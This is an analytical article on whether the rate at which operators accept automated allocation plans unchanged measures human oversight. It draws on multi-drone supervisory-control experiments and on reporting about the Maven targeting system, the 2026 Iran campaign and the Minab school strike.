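# Unmodified acceptance of automated allocation plans as a measure of human oversight

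## What an unmodified acceptance rate counts

An *allocation plan* assigns vehicles or weapons to tasks or targets. Software generates the plan and offers it to a person, the operator, who can approve it as it stands, change it or reject it. The *unmodified acceptance rate* is the share of offered plans that the operator approves without changes. The rate is easy to collect because software can log every approval and edit. Whether it measures how much the operator contributes to the decisions depends first on what is counted.

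Six aircraft searching a flooded district might have twelve tasks: eight areas to search, three stranded vehicles to revisit and one radio relay to hold in place. If any aircraft can take any task, there are 6 to the power 12, or about 2.2 billion, ways to assign the tasks, not counting the order in which each aircraft does them. Software finds good plans for such problems quickly. The planner that Cummings, How and colleagues describe in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* needed less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks. The operator then sees the plan as a list (task 1 to aircraft 4, task 2 to aircraft 1, and so on) or as a picture that sums up the list.

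### How one person comes to supervise several vehicles

Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes the control of an unmanned aircraft as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying. The next loop is navigation, which gets the aircraft to its waypoints on time and keeps it out of danger areas. The outermost loop is the mission, including the use of sensors and other payload. An operator who flies one aircraft by hand has little attention left for its camera, let alone for a second aircraft. When software handles the flying and much of the navigation, the same operator can attend to the missions of several aircraft.

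How many aircraft one operator can handle depends on what the operator has to do with them. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) worked with experienced military operators and concluded that one person could supervise up to 15 aircraft by monitoring their health and status, but could control the mission and payload of no more than three. Interest in such ratios is partly financial, since fewer operators mean less training and lower staff costs.

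The person's remaining task is largely judgement. In their introduction to a NATO report on supervising uninhabited vehicles, Draper and van Breda expect the supervisor of several autonomous vehicles to judge rapidly whether the vehicles' decisions are appropriate and how they affect the overall mission. Approving an allocation plan is a judgement of this kind.

### What the operator approves

The simulation that Cummings and colleagues used, OPS-USERS, shows what approval can involve. Each vehicle's onboard computer calculates how much a task would add to the score of its vehicle's plan and sends that figure to the other vehicles as a bid. The highest bidder gets the task, and the rounds continue until no two vehicles hold the same task. A second planner, on the ground, runs a central version of the same procedure for the operator. When it finds a plan predicted to perform 10% better than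 the current one, a button on the operator's map turns green and flashes.

Pressing the button opens a screen with three schedules side by side: the current one, the proposed one and a working copy. Coloured shapes show how much ground each schedule would search and what share of the tasks at each priority level it includes. The operator can accept the proposal immediately, or cancel and keep the current schedule. The operator can also drag a left-out task into the working copy to see whether the planner can fit it in (a "what if" query), and then accept that version.

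No plan reaches the vehicles without this approval, but it covers only the list of tasks. The software chooses the vehicle for each task. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) explain in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that the vehicles can later swap tasks among themselves without human intervention. In the flood example, an operator of such a system would approve twelve tasks but not their assignment to particular aircraft. Aircraft 2 and aircraft 5 could exchange search areas a minute later, and the log would still record the plan as unmodified. An acceptance rate from this type of system therefore cannot measure whether operators agree with the software's choice of vehicles.

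### Consent and exception

Under *management by consent*, the plan runs only if the operator approves it. Under *management by exception*, the plan runs if the operator does nothing, though the operator has a limited time to stop it. Both terms are in Billings's list of automation modes, which Olson and Wuennenberg apply to unmanned aircraft in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*. Cummings and Mitchell place consent at level 5 and exception at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation.

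Cummings and Mitchell used management by exception in one condition of an experiment with four simulated aircraft. Up to 30 seconds before an aircraft armed or fired a weapon, a box appeared beside its timeline that let the operator veto the action. Without a veto, the software went ahead if the action met the preset rules of engagement. The record would have been the same whether the operator had checked the strike and allowed it or had been looking at a different aircraft.

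These boxes concerned arming and firing, but the same logic applies to allocation. Suppose that the flood planner offers a new plan and the operator does nothing for 30 seconds. Under exception, the six aircraft set off on the new plan and the log records an unmodified acceptance. Under consent, neither happens. In OPS-USERS the vehicles keep following the last plan that the operator approved, so silence can't reasonably be read as approval of the new one. A 90% acceptance rate can therefore occur under exception without anyone pressing a button to accept a plan, whereas under consent it requires someone to press a button for nine plans in ten.

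Neither arrangement ensures that the operator has understood the plan. Olson and Wuennenberg note that consent is "informed" only if the operator has enough information and time, which may be hard to provide under time pressure. Management by exception removes the need for prior approval but may be even more demanding for the operator, who has to recognise what the system is doing, and why, before stepping in.

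Many systems also mix the modes. In OPS-USERS, the operator must approve the task list and every weapon launch, while the software handles refuelling on its own. An acceptance rate for a whole system may therefore pool decisions that a person had to make with decisions that went ahead by default.

### Choices that change the number

Suppose the flood planner offers 100 new plans under management by consent during one shift. The operator opens 60 and lets the other 40 lapse. Of the 60, the operator approves 45 unchanged, edits and then approves 10, and cancels 5. The operator then changes 9 of the 45 within a minute of approving them. Each rate in the table, calculated from these invented figures, is a defensible measure of how often the operator accepts a plan unchanged.

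| What goes into the count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, with lapsed ones as not accepted | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Opened plans only, minus those with an edit within a minute | 36 of 60 | 60% |
| Opened plans only | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Plans that the operator approved in some form | 45 of 55 | 82% |
| All offers, if lapsed ones had run by default (exception) | 85 of 100 | 85% |

The operator does the same things in every row, so the gap between 45% and 75% comes entirely from the ignored prompts, whose meaning is unclear. Clare and colleagues distinguish between a prompt (a notice that a new plan is ready), the operator's decision to open the plan, and the decision to accept it. In their experiment, operators could set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off, which happened at some point in 10 of 87 trials. The initial interval between prompts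 made no significant difference to how often, on average, operators opened a plan. Operators were working at their own pace to some extent, and an ignored prompt was not necessarily a refusal.

Ignoring the prompts need not have been a sign of careful independence either. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) found that operators who ignored the prompts and imposed their own rapid replans increased their workload and held back the vehicles' performance. A study's results can depend on whether it includes such operators. In the OPS-USERS experiment described above, 9 of 31 participants answered the prompts as instructed, and the published figure for how often operators changed the plans covers only those 9.

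Prompts also expire, typically because a newer plan has replaced the old one. Counting expired prompts as refusals would record slow responses as disagreement, while leaving them out would hide that plans were arriving faster than the operator could deal with them. It seems better to report expired prompts separately.

The number of offers is a design decision. OPS-USERS could typically produce a theoretically better plan every ten seconds, but the experimenters held plans back so that prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. A ten-minute session would have about 20, 13 or 5 prompts. An operator who accepted five plans unchanged would have a rate of 25% with prompts every 30 seconds and 100% with prompts every 120 seconds.

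Some operators who dislike a plan will ask for another one instead of editing it. If the operator of the six aircraft rejects three plans and approves the fourth, the acceptance rate is 25% per plan but 100% per situation. The approved plan contains no human edit, although the operator has plainly steered the outcome. The same problem arises with the "what if" query, in which the operator drags in a task and the planner rebuilds the schedule around it. The software produces the new schedule, but only because the operator wanted something different. Cummings and colleagues treat this as disagreement with the planner, which seems right. Scrutiny is harder to see in a log when an operator tries several queries, finds nothing better and accepts the original proposal. That operator has examined the plan closely, but the acceptance still counts as unmodified.

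An operator may approve a plan in order to get the aircraft moving, then repair it a minute later once they are under way. This is effectively a modification, but a count that stops at the moment of approval misses it. The operator may also edit the plan because of a fourth stranded vehicle that nobody knew about when the plan went out, in which case the plan was fine when approved. A fixed time window cannot distinguish these two cases, but a record of what new information arrived between the approval and the edit could, at least in part.

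### Whole plans and single assignments

In some studies, a plan is a single choice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had participants pick the better of two vehicles for each mission, with a software recommendation in one block of trials and without one in another. Because each mission has only one assignment, the rate for plans equals the rate for assignments. The flood plan has twelve assignments, so the two rates can differ.

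Suppose that the operator leaves each of the twelve assignments alone 96% of the time, and that a change to one has no bearing on a change to any other. The chance that all twelve survive is 0.96 multiplied by itself twelve times:

0.96¹² ≈ 0.61

If an operator leaves each assignment alone 96% of the time, independently of the others, only about 61% of twelve-task plans pass untouched. A report could therefore give the same operator an acceptance rate of 96% by counting assignments or 61% by counting plans. The gap widens as plans get larger. With thirty tasks, about 29% of plans would pass, though the operator is no more critical than before. For 96% of twelve-task plans to pass, the operator would have to leave each assignment alone about 99.7% of the time.

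The assumption of independence affects this result and is probably wrong. At 96% per assignment, the operator makes on average 0.48 changes per plan. If no plan received more than one change, 48% of plans would contain a change and 52% would be accepted unmodified. If the operator instead changed every assignment in a few plans and none in the rest, 96% would be accepted unmodified. The same assignment rate is therefore consistent with any plan rate between 52% and 96%. Changes to an allocation tend to cluster, because an aircraft that loses one task has room for another. If every edited plan contained exactly one swap between two aircraft, each edit would change two assignments and 76% of plans would be accepted unmodified. A rate is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of assignments per plan and indicates how the edits cluster.

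### Three readings of a high rate

Even when everyone agrees on the count, a high rate has several possible explanations. One is *justified trust*, in which the operator accepts plans on good evidence that the planner is right in that case or in similar ones. Another is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. A third is lack of time, when the operator would have examined the plan, and might have changed it, but had to act or move on first.

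An unmodified acceptance rate counts plans accepted without changes, whether or not the operator reviewed them. For comparison with their participants, Cummings and colleagues had one person act as a perfectly obedient operator, who accepted every proposed schedule in 27 trials and generally responded in under half a second. That person's acceptance rate was 100% by design, but a careful expert with an excellent planner might also score 100%.

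Automation bias is a way of reaching a decision and is distinct from the errors that may follow. Gegoff and colleagues use *misuse* for accepting incorrect automated advice and *disuse* for rejecting correct advice. An operator who approves a sound plan without looking at it shows automation bias but commits no misuse, while one who checks a bad plan carefully, misses the fault and approves it commits misuse without automation bias. Disuse lowers the acceptance rate, so a lower rate is not in itself a sign of better oversight.

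Counting either error requires knowing which plans deserved approval. A *flawed plan* is one that a competent reviewer with full information and enough time would change or reject, such as a plan that sends an aircraft to a search area without enough fuel to return. A *seeded fault* is a flawed plan that researchers insert on purpose to see whether the operator catches it. Researchers can then report separate *conditional acceptance rates* for sound and flawed plans instead of one combined rate.

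Whether an operator can catch a fault also depends on *transparency*, meaning how much an interface shows of the planner's goals, reasons and expected outcomes. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the software sometimes omitted a relevant condition, such as traffic on the route, from its calculation. One version of the display showed only the resulting scores, so a participant had to redo the calculation to find the mistake. A fuller version showed which conditions had gone into each score, so a participant could see that one was missing.

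## How often operators leave plans unchanged in multi-vehicle studies

Researchers have mostly run multi-vehicle experiments to measure how well a person and an automated planner perform together. They logged targets found, area searched and how long operators were busy, and recorded what operators did with proposed plans mainly to explain those results. The published figures therefore tend to describe actions related to acceptance, such as opening a plan, querying it or assigning a vehicle by hand. Few of these figures can be converted directly into the share of plans left unchanged, though some put limits on it.

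### Answering the prompts

In the first OPS-USERS prompting experiment, Cummings and colleagues prompted operators at fixed intervals, though operators could also open the planner's latest proposal whenever they liked. In their follow-up, Clare and colleagues report the best-known behavioural finding, that at least a third of the operators ignored the preset intervals. This finding concerns how operators responded to the prompts, before any choice to accept, reject or modify a plan.

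Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, calls the operators who worked well with the planner "Consenters". They performed better and had a lower workload. Cummings and colleagues link poor performance to disagreement about when to consider a new plan, so consent here means opening the plan when prompted. The label therefore doesn't show how often an operator left plans unchanged. A Consenter could in principle have cancelled every plan, and an operator who ignored every prompt could have opened plans at other times and accepted them all unchanged.

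In surveys after each trial, about 35% of participants reported frustration with the planner. One wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Such frustration might lead an operator to edit more plans, or to give up and accept them.

In the follow-up, 29 operators could set the interval with a dial. Each did three 15-minute sessions, one with the dial initially at 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120. Operators moved the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions, most often when it started at 120 seconds (21 of 29 operators, against 17 at 30 seconds and 16 at 45). The interval they set correlated with the interval at which they opened plans (ρ = 0.325). Clare and colleagues describe the two as closely aligned, which seems generous, since a correlation of that size leaves about nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

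The follow-up reports only how often operators opened plans, not how many they accepted, rejected or edited. Twenty openings in a session could mean twenty unmodified acceptances, twenty cancellations or any mixture.

In the follow-up, operators differed more in how often they opened plans when the prompts started slowly. The standard deviation of the average gap between openings was 13.0 seconds in sessions where prompts began at 120-second intervals, and 6.5 seconds where they began at 30-second intervals. If a rate were calculated from such logs by pooling all opened plans, the operators who opened the most would have the most weight, so the rate could largely reflect the habits of a few of them.

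Operators approved only the task list, so an operator who disliked where a vehicle was searching had to create a new search task on the map and let the vehicles bid again.

### Queries on the comparison screen

*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013), a doctoral thesis, comes closer to reporting an edit rate. Its data come from 30 participants who each flew two 20-minute missions. In this version of OPS-USERS, the button flashed to prompt the operator whenever the planner had a schedule that scored at least 5% better than the current one, rather than at fixed intervals.

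At the start of a mission, operators tried a "what if" query on 17% of the proposed schedules. This rose to nearly 33% after five minutes and stayed roughly there until the end.

These figures can't be read as acceptance rates of 83% and 67%, because operators could cancel a proposal without querying it. A query could also leave the proposal unchanged if the vehicles were already fully committed. Some operators could also change a schedule by altering the planner's priorities.

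The rise from 17% to 33% has several possible causes. The share of time operators were busy fell from about 60% to about 30% over the mission, so they may have had more time to experiment. They were also learning the system. The ten targets were hidden at the outset, so operators may have had few left-out tasks to drag into the plan during the first minutes. The averages don't show which of these explains the rise.

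Clare also compared the 11 missions that covered the most ground with the 26 that covered the least. In the high-coverage missions, operators opened plans more often, spent less time evaluating them and created more search tasks. They also reported less satisfaction with the planner's schedules. Across all missions, less satisfied operators tended to create more search tasks (a correlation of −0.394).

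Operators create search tasks on the map, outside the comparison screen. A dissatisfied operator could draw a search task over a neglected area, wait for the planner to include it and accept the next schedule unchanged. A log of schedule edits would not record that intervention. However, the comparison of the best and worst missions has limits. When Clare sorted missions by targets found instead of ground covered, operators' actions did not differ significantly between the two groups.

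### Changing the priorities and then accepting

The same 60 missions formed an experiment on whether operators should be able to change what the planner tries to achieve. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, put each participant in charge of four vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The planner ranks possible schedules with an objective function, a formula that scores each schedule on chosen quantities. The experiment offered five of these:

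- ground covered
- search and loiter tasks that the operator had created
- targets tracked
- hostile targets destroyed
- fuel efficiency

A panel on the comparison screen let operators switch the quantities on and off. Selected quantities had a weight of 1.0 and deselected ones 0.05, except that deselecting target destruction set its weight to zero. A single click could have a large effect. When ground coverage was the priority, the vehicles did not carry out the operator's own search tasks and stopped actively tracking targets they had already found, to explore as much new ground as possible.

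Ten participants had radio buttons and could select only one quantity at a time, ten had checkboxes and could select any combination, and ten had a fixed formula. Radio-button operators changed the priorities at least once in 66.8% of their visits to the comparison screen, and checkbox operators in 35.5%. The two groups averaged 28.3 and 12.4 changes per mission, respectively. Dividing these totals by the average number of changes per visit (0.85 and 0.45) suggests that operators opened the screen about 33 and 28 times in 20 minutes, or once every 36 to 44 seconds.

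An operator might see that a proposed schedule leaves much of the map unsearched, select ground coverage as a priority, and accept the new schedule without dragging in any tasks. This is an unmodified acceptance if the log counts only edits to the schedule, but not if it also counts changes to the priorities. If both kinds of change count, radio-button operators could have accepted plans unmodified in at most 33.2% of visits, and checkbox operators in at most 64.5%. If only schedule edits count, the rate could be as high as 100% for both groups. Clare and colleagues do not report how many visits ended with an accepted plan.

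Radio-button operators probably made more changes because the panel forced them to switch back and forth to pursue two goals. Four of the ten complained in writing about this restriction. Their extra changes did not improve overall mission performance, although these operators found more targets in the first five minutes of missions whose instructions changed partway through. They also answered questions about the mission less accurately than checkbox operators. Three participants destroyed a target while their instructions forbade it, and all three had radio buttons. That is a small number, and the researchers could not tell whether inexperience, training or design was the cause. Still, using frequent plan changes as a sign of better oversight would have favored the radio-button group.

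The two sets of figures can be combined into a rough limit. In Clare's doctoral thesis, operators changed the priorities on about half of occasions, except between the fifth and tenth minutes, when they did so on about a quarter. Those values fit the two groups that had a panel. Suppose that these operators also made queries at the average rate of 33%. In the second half of the mission:

- if queries and priority changes never fell in the same visit, operators did neither in 17% of visits
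- if the two were independent of each other, operators did neither in about 34%
- if every query came with a priority change, operators did neither in 50%

Between the fifth and tenth minutes, the same calculation gives 42%, 50% and 67%. Some of the untouched proposals will have been cancelled, so operators presumably accepted a smaller share without intervening on the screen. These are estimates from rounded averages, and the query rate may have differed between the groups. Even so, operators who had both tools seem to have used at least one on a large share of the schedules they opened.

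### Six drones and manual assignments

In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015) let people directly control which vehicle did each task, unlike operators in OPS-USERS. Forty participants worked in pairs, each pair using six simulated drones to search a disaster area for 20 hidden targets. One person handled the plan and the other watched the camera feeds. Each pair did four runs of up to ten minutes, two with an automated planner and two with manual assignment only. In one run of each type, three drones dropped out at unexpected times.

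The planner used max-sum, an algorithm that finds an allocation by passing messages between drones and tasks. Each task j sends drone i a value for every option x open to that drone. The value, written rⱼᵢ(x), represents the best total that the part of the team connected through that task could achieve if the drone took option x. It depends on travel time, task priority and how well each drone suits the task. The drone adds the values from all the tasks connected to it:

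zᵢ(x) = Σⱼ rⱼᵢ(x)

It then takes the option with the highest total. The totals are exact on networks without loops, and the method gives a good approximation on networks with loops.

When the operator manually assigns a drone to a task by clicking on the drone and then the task, that task becomes the drone's only option, and max-sum recalculates the rest of the plan around it. Suppose max-sum has sent drone A to point X, B to Y and C to Z, and the operator sends A to Y instead. B might then take X, in which case the log would record one manual assignment even though two drones had new destinations. In other cases, one manual assignment could change the destination of every drone in the team.

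With the planner, participants made an average of 5.7 manual assignments per run when no drones dropped out and 4.9 when three did. Without the planner, the averages were 27.4 and 24.5. The difference between working with and without the planner was statistically significant. Ramchurn and colleagues used this comparison to check that people had adopted the planner. If participants had overridden it so often that they made about as many manual assignments with it as without it, the experiment would not have tested automated planning.

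Manual assignments fell by about four-fifths with the planner, but the share of its assignments that participants accepted cannot be calculated from this figure. Ramchurn and colleagues do not report how many allocations the planner proposed or how many went ahead unchanged. Without the planner, people had to make every assignment and reassignment themselves. With it, max-sum could produce a new allocation on request, after a completed task or after a drop-out, so it may have proposed far more than 27 assignments in a run.

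Even if the number of allocations were known, the rate of unchanged plans would depend on how much the manual assignments were concentrated in a few of them. The interviews contain a hint of such clustering, since participants who replaced one drone sometimes disliked how max-sum then assigned the others and reassigned those too.

It is also unclear how many allocations waited for approval. Ramchurn and colleagues describe the system as letting people check, modify and then enact the new plan after a drop-out. But they report that max-sum reallocated drones automatically after drop-outs and completed tasks, and that some participants disagreed with the new allocations. Some of those reallocations may therefore have run under management by exception, without waiting for approval.

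The interviews and video recordings show that people could treat the allocations they left unchanged in very different ways. One participant described watching the next allocation "from the corner of my eye", and another called the planner "right most of the time but it's not perfect". But in the runs with max-sum, the person in charge of the plan also spent more time helping a partner label targets. The plan and the camera feeds were on separate screens, so the helper lost sight of the plan, and some allocations may have passed unmodified because nobody was looking at them.

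Participants also influenced the planner in advance. Some sent two drones to search an important area, knowing that if one dropped out, max-sum would reassign its task to the other. These operators would then have little reason to edit the plan, so, as in the OPS-USERS missions, the number of edits understates how much people shaped the result.

The max-sum planner did not significantly change the number of targets that pairs found. When drones dropped out, it saved the operator an average of 32 mouse clicks. It did not consistently reduce reported workload, however. The workload score was higher with the planner when no drones dropped out (35.2 against 28.9) and slightly lower when some did (29.9 against 31.0).

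### Proposed plans in the cockpit

Two recent designs would have pilots decide whether to accept a plan while also managing their own aircraft. Mendes Pedro and Schulte (2025), in *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions*, describe a system for a military helicopter. The pilot picks a tactic, such as a coordinated attack on several targets, and the software selects the drones and divides the work. The pilot must then accept the plan, decline it or make small changes. In an attack, the pilot must also confirm that each target is a threat and, after the strike, that it has been destroyed. A log of plan approvals would therefore cover only some of the pilot's decisions.

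*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes an interface that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing for fighter pilots, several of whom helped design it. When a problem arises with the current plan, the screen shows that plan beside the proposed alternatives, with each plan's expected success rate, level of risk and score for how well it meets the mission's objectives. In one example, an air-defence missile system appears near a runway that the drones were due to attack, and the software proposes plans A and B. The map and timeline show which drone would take which target, and when, under each plan. The pilot can choose one or adapt it.

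An acceptance rate would be harder to interpret if the system offered alternative plans. A pilot who compares plans A and B and picks B unchanged has still made a real decision. The unmodified acceptance rate would again depend on what is counted, at 50% of plans but 100% of situations. If one plan is clearly worse, the choice may take little judgment, but the rates would be the same.

Both papers present designs and report no acceptance data. Mendes Pedro and Schulte planned tests with German Army pilots, and Ernst and colleagues planned an evaluation with fighter pilots.

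### The figures side by side

The table lists the measure closest to unmodified acceptance in each study. The doctoral thesis and the study of adjustable priorities use data from the same 60 missions, so they are not independent evidence. Direct acceptance rates are easier to find in experiments where researchers controlled whether each recommendation was correct.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Value |
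|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and colleagues, fixed prompts | Not stated in the follow-up | Operators who ignored the preset prompts | At least a third |
| Clare and colleagues, adjustable prompts | 29 | Sessions in which the operator changed the prompt interval | 54 of 87 (62%); no acceptance rate given |
| Clare, doctoral thesis | 30 | Proposed schedules on which the operator tried a "what if" query | 17% at the start, about 33% after five minutes |
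| Clare and colleagues, adjustable priorities | 20 of the same 30 | Visits to the comparison screen with a change of priorities | 66.8% with radio buttons, 35.5% with checkboxes; no acceptance rate given |
| Ramchurn and colleagues | 40, in pairs | Manual assignments per run | 5.7 and 4.9 with the planner, 27.4 and 24.5 without; no acceptance rate given |
| Mendes Pedro and Schulte | No trial reported | None | No acceptance rate given |
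| Ernst and colleagues | No trial reported | None | No acceptance rate given |

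## What is known about acceptance in fielded planning tools

The operators in the experiments directed simulated vehicles, so a bad plan could only lower their scores. Armed forces and space agencies use planning software for real operations, but they publish even less about what people do with its proposals. No approval or edit rate appears to be public for the Maven Smart System, the main US targeting software, or for comparable Israeli systems. The public record consists mostly of target counts, usage figures, workflow descriptions and a few accounts by users.

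Many of those accounts concern *nomination*, which comes before allocation. Nomination is the proposal that a particular object, building or person is a target, and allocation is the proposal that a particular aircraft, missile or gun should attack it. In the flood example, nomination would mean deciding that a shape on the camera feed is a stranded vehicle, and allocation would mean choosing which aircraft goes to look. An operator can agree with the target and still change the aircraft, so an acceptance rate for nominations can't be used as an acceptance rate for allocation plans.

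### From detection to strike in the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. The software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces the workflow together from public demonstrations, news reports and unpublished Palantir documents. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

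Computer-vision models search satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around each potential target. People review and validate the labels. A user selects a detected target, and an algorithm can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, and orders the strike from the same screen.

Allocation happens in the ranked list, where each proposal assigns one weapon or aircraft to one target. It is less clear what counts as a modification. A user who picks the second-ranked aircraft because the first is needed elsewhere has overruled the software's recommendation, but a log might record this as an ordinary menu choice. Some proposals contain more that a person could edit. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer,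 as saying that Maven also generates courses of action that cover attack routes and munitions.

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. In her account, soldiers identify and locate the target, check that it is lawful, set its priority and assign it to a firing unit. The software then passes a strike request up the chain of command for approval. The demonstrations can give the impression that one person at a computer does all of this.

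Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the wider planning process, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. The last column of the table gives the kind of decision each step involves.

| Who | What they do | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Asks for targeting options | Neither |
| Intelligence directorate | Builds a database of possible targets and a no-strike list | Nomination |
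| Weaponeer | Matches targets with available munitions | Allocation |
| Lawyer | Advises the commander on the consequences of strikes | Review |
| Strategy and plans directorate | Turns the database into a war plan | Both |
| Operations | Issues air tasking orders to units | Allocation |

Defense One concludes that Maven shortens at least some of these stages and notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets. The public descriptions don't make clear whether a commander who approves a strike also reviews the weaponeer's choice of weapon or just accepts it.

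People may also have fewer points at which to object. In an interview for The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson said that the 18th Airborne Corps used to have people at six key steps but, with Maven, cut these to two, the decision to act and the action itself. AI would support the assessments along the way. If that is right, one approval now covers judgements that people used to make separately, and acceptance rates from before and after the change would not be comparable. It is uncertain how far this applied in Iran, where RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, finds the degree of human oversight unclear.

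### The tempo of the 2026 Iran campaign

The US air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. CSIS puts the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, or about 42 an hour. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare cites a White House count that matches this total.

Strike totals count only the targets that were struck. The 13,000 targets struck could have come from 13,000 proposals that nobody changed, or from 30,000 proposals of which people rejected more than half. The pace of strikes also doesn't show how long anyone looked at each target, because staff can prepare targets before a war starts and many people can work on different targets at once. Critics argue, however, that the pace left too little time for checking.

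How much of the pace was due to software is uncertain. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to seconds. Interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson pointed out that Central Command had not named Maven, although her own reporting identified it as the system in use. She also said that the first day's total was not necessarily the result of AI.

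GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) repeats Manson's report that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The Verge describes these figures as targets hit, but the campaign averaged about 340 a day, so the 5,000 looks more like a capacity than a record of strikes. Probasco reports an Army goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A count that includes dismissals would be more useful here than a count of strikes, but Probasco's figure is only a goal.

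The Pentagon has also released usage figures. According to Breaking Defense, classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next during the campaign, and daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. It's hard to infer anything about acceptance from these figures, because a planner who asks ten questions about a target and then rejects it will use more tokens than one who accepts the target at a glance.

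### "Accept, accept, accept"

The best-known account of someone approving Maven's output comes from Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). According to GZERO Media's summary, an army artillery targeter was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on the screen, with little indication of why the software had flagged them. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), quotes an officer, apparently the same man, who described agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato".

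The targeter was accepting nominations, meaning he agreed that the objects on his screen were potential targets. The account doesn't cover which gun or aircraft would attack them, and it describes only one person's practice. Neither summary gives the number of targets he rejected or the share of accepted targets that turned out to be wrong.

The accuracy of the nominations partly determines how worrying the clicking is. Tech Brew reports that in US military testing, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts. If a targeter had accepted every detection at that accuracy, about 40 in 100 acceptances would have been mistakes. Accuracy also varies with conditions. Manson told The Verge that the algorithms could not recognise tanks in the snow in Ukraine until developers retrained them on new images. The targeter may have used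 a much better or much worse version than the one tested.

His click may not have been the last check either. Kraus notes that in 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine as many as 267 "points of interest" in a single day. Ukrainian forces then used them to choose what to attack, so an American's acceptance alone did not authorise a strike.

In other cases, the path from detection to attack has been short. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid near the Syrian village of Barisha, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. A log of allocation plans would not have recorded the software's part in the strike.

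### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* puts the number of dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, and other counts go up to 175. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility.

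In March, US officials told the *New York Times* that the mistake was due to human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In September, Bloomberg published a more detailed account, citing officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Several Indian news outlets repeated Bloomberg's account, so their reports do not independently confirm it.

In that account, an intelligence analyst had noted changes to the site in 2019, but the notes were stored outside the main targeting database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and that no member of those teams reviewed the site. Before the campaign, Maven had helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated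 imagery* reports that officials said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence.

The officials therefore criticised how people relied on the software. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. The Pentagon had not released its full investigation by late September 2026.

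Defense One had earlier made the stronger claim that the strike showed Maven moving the targeting process faster than people could validate it. It inferred this from preliminary findings. Bloomberg later reported a compressed timetable, which is consistent with that claim, but the old database entry and the separate notes would have been a problem however fast the process moved.

The error was nominating a school as a target. A Tomahawk may have been technically suitable for the building, and someone who checked only the weapon, route and timing would have had no reason to change the plan. The published accounts don't report who approved the strike, how long that person spent on it or whether anyone changed the plan.

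### Fire Factory and Lavender

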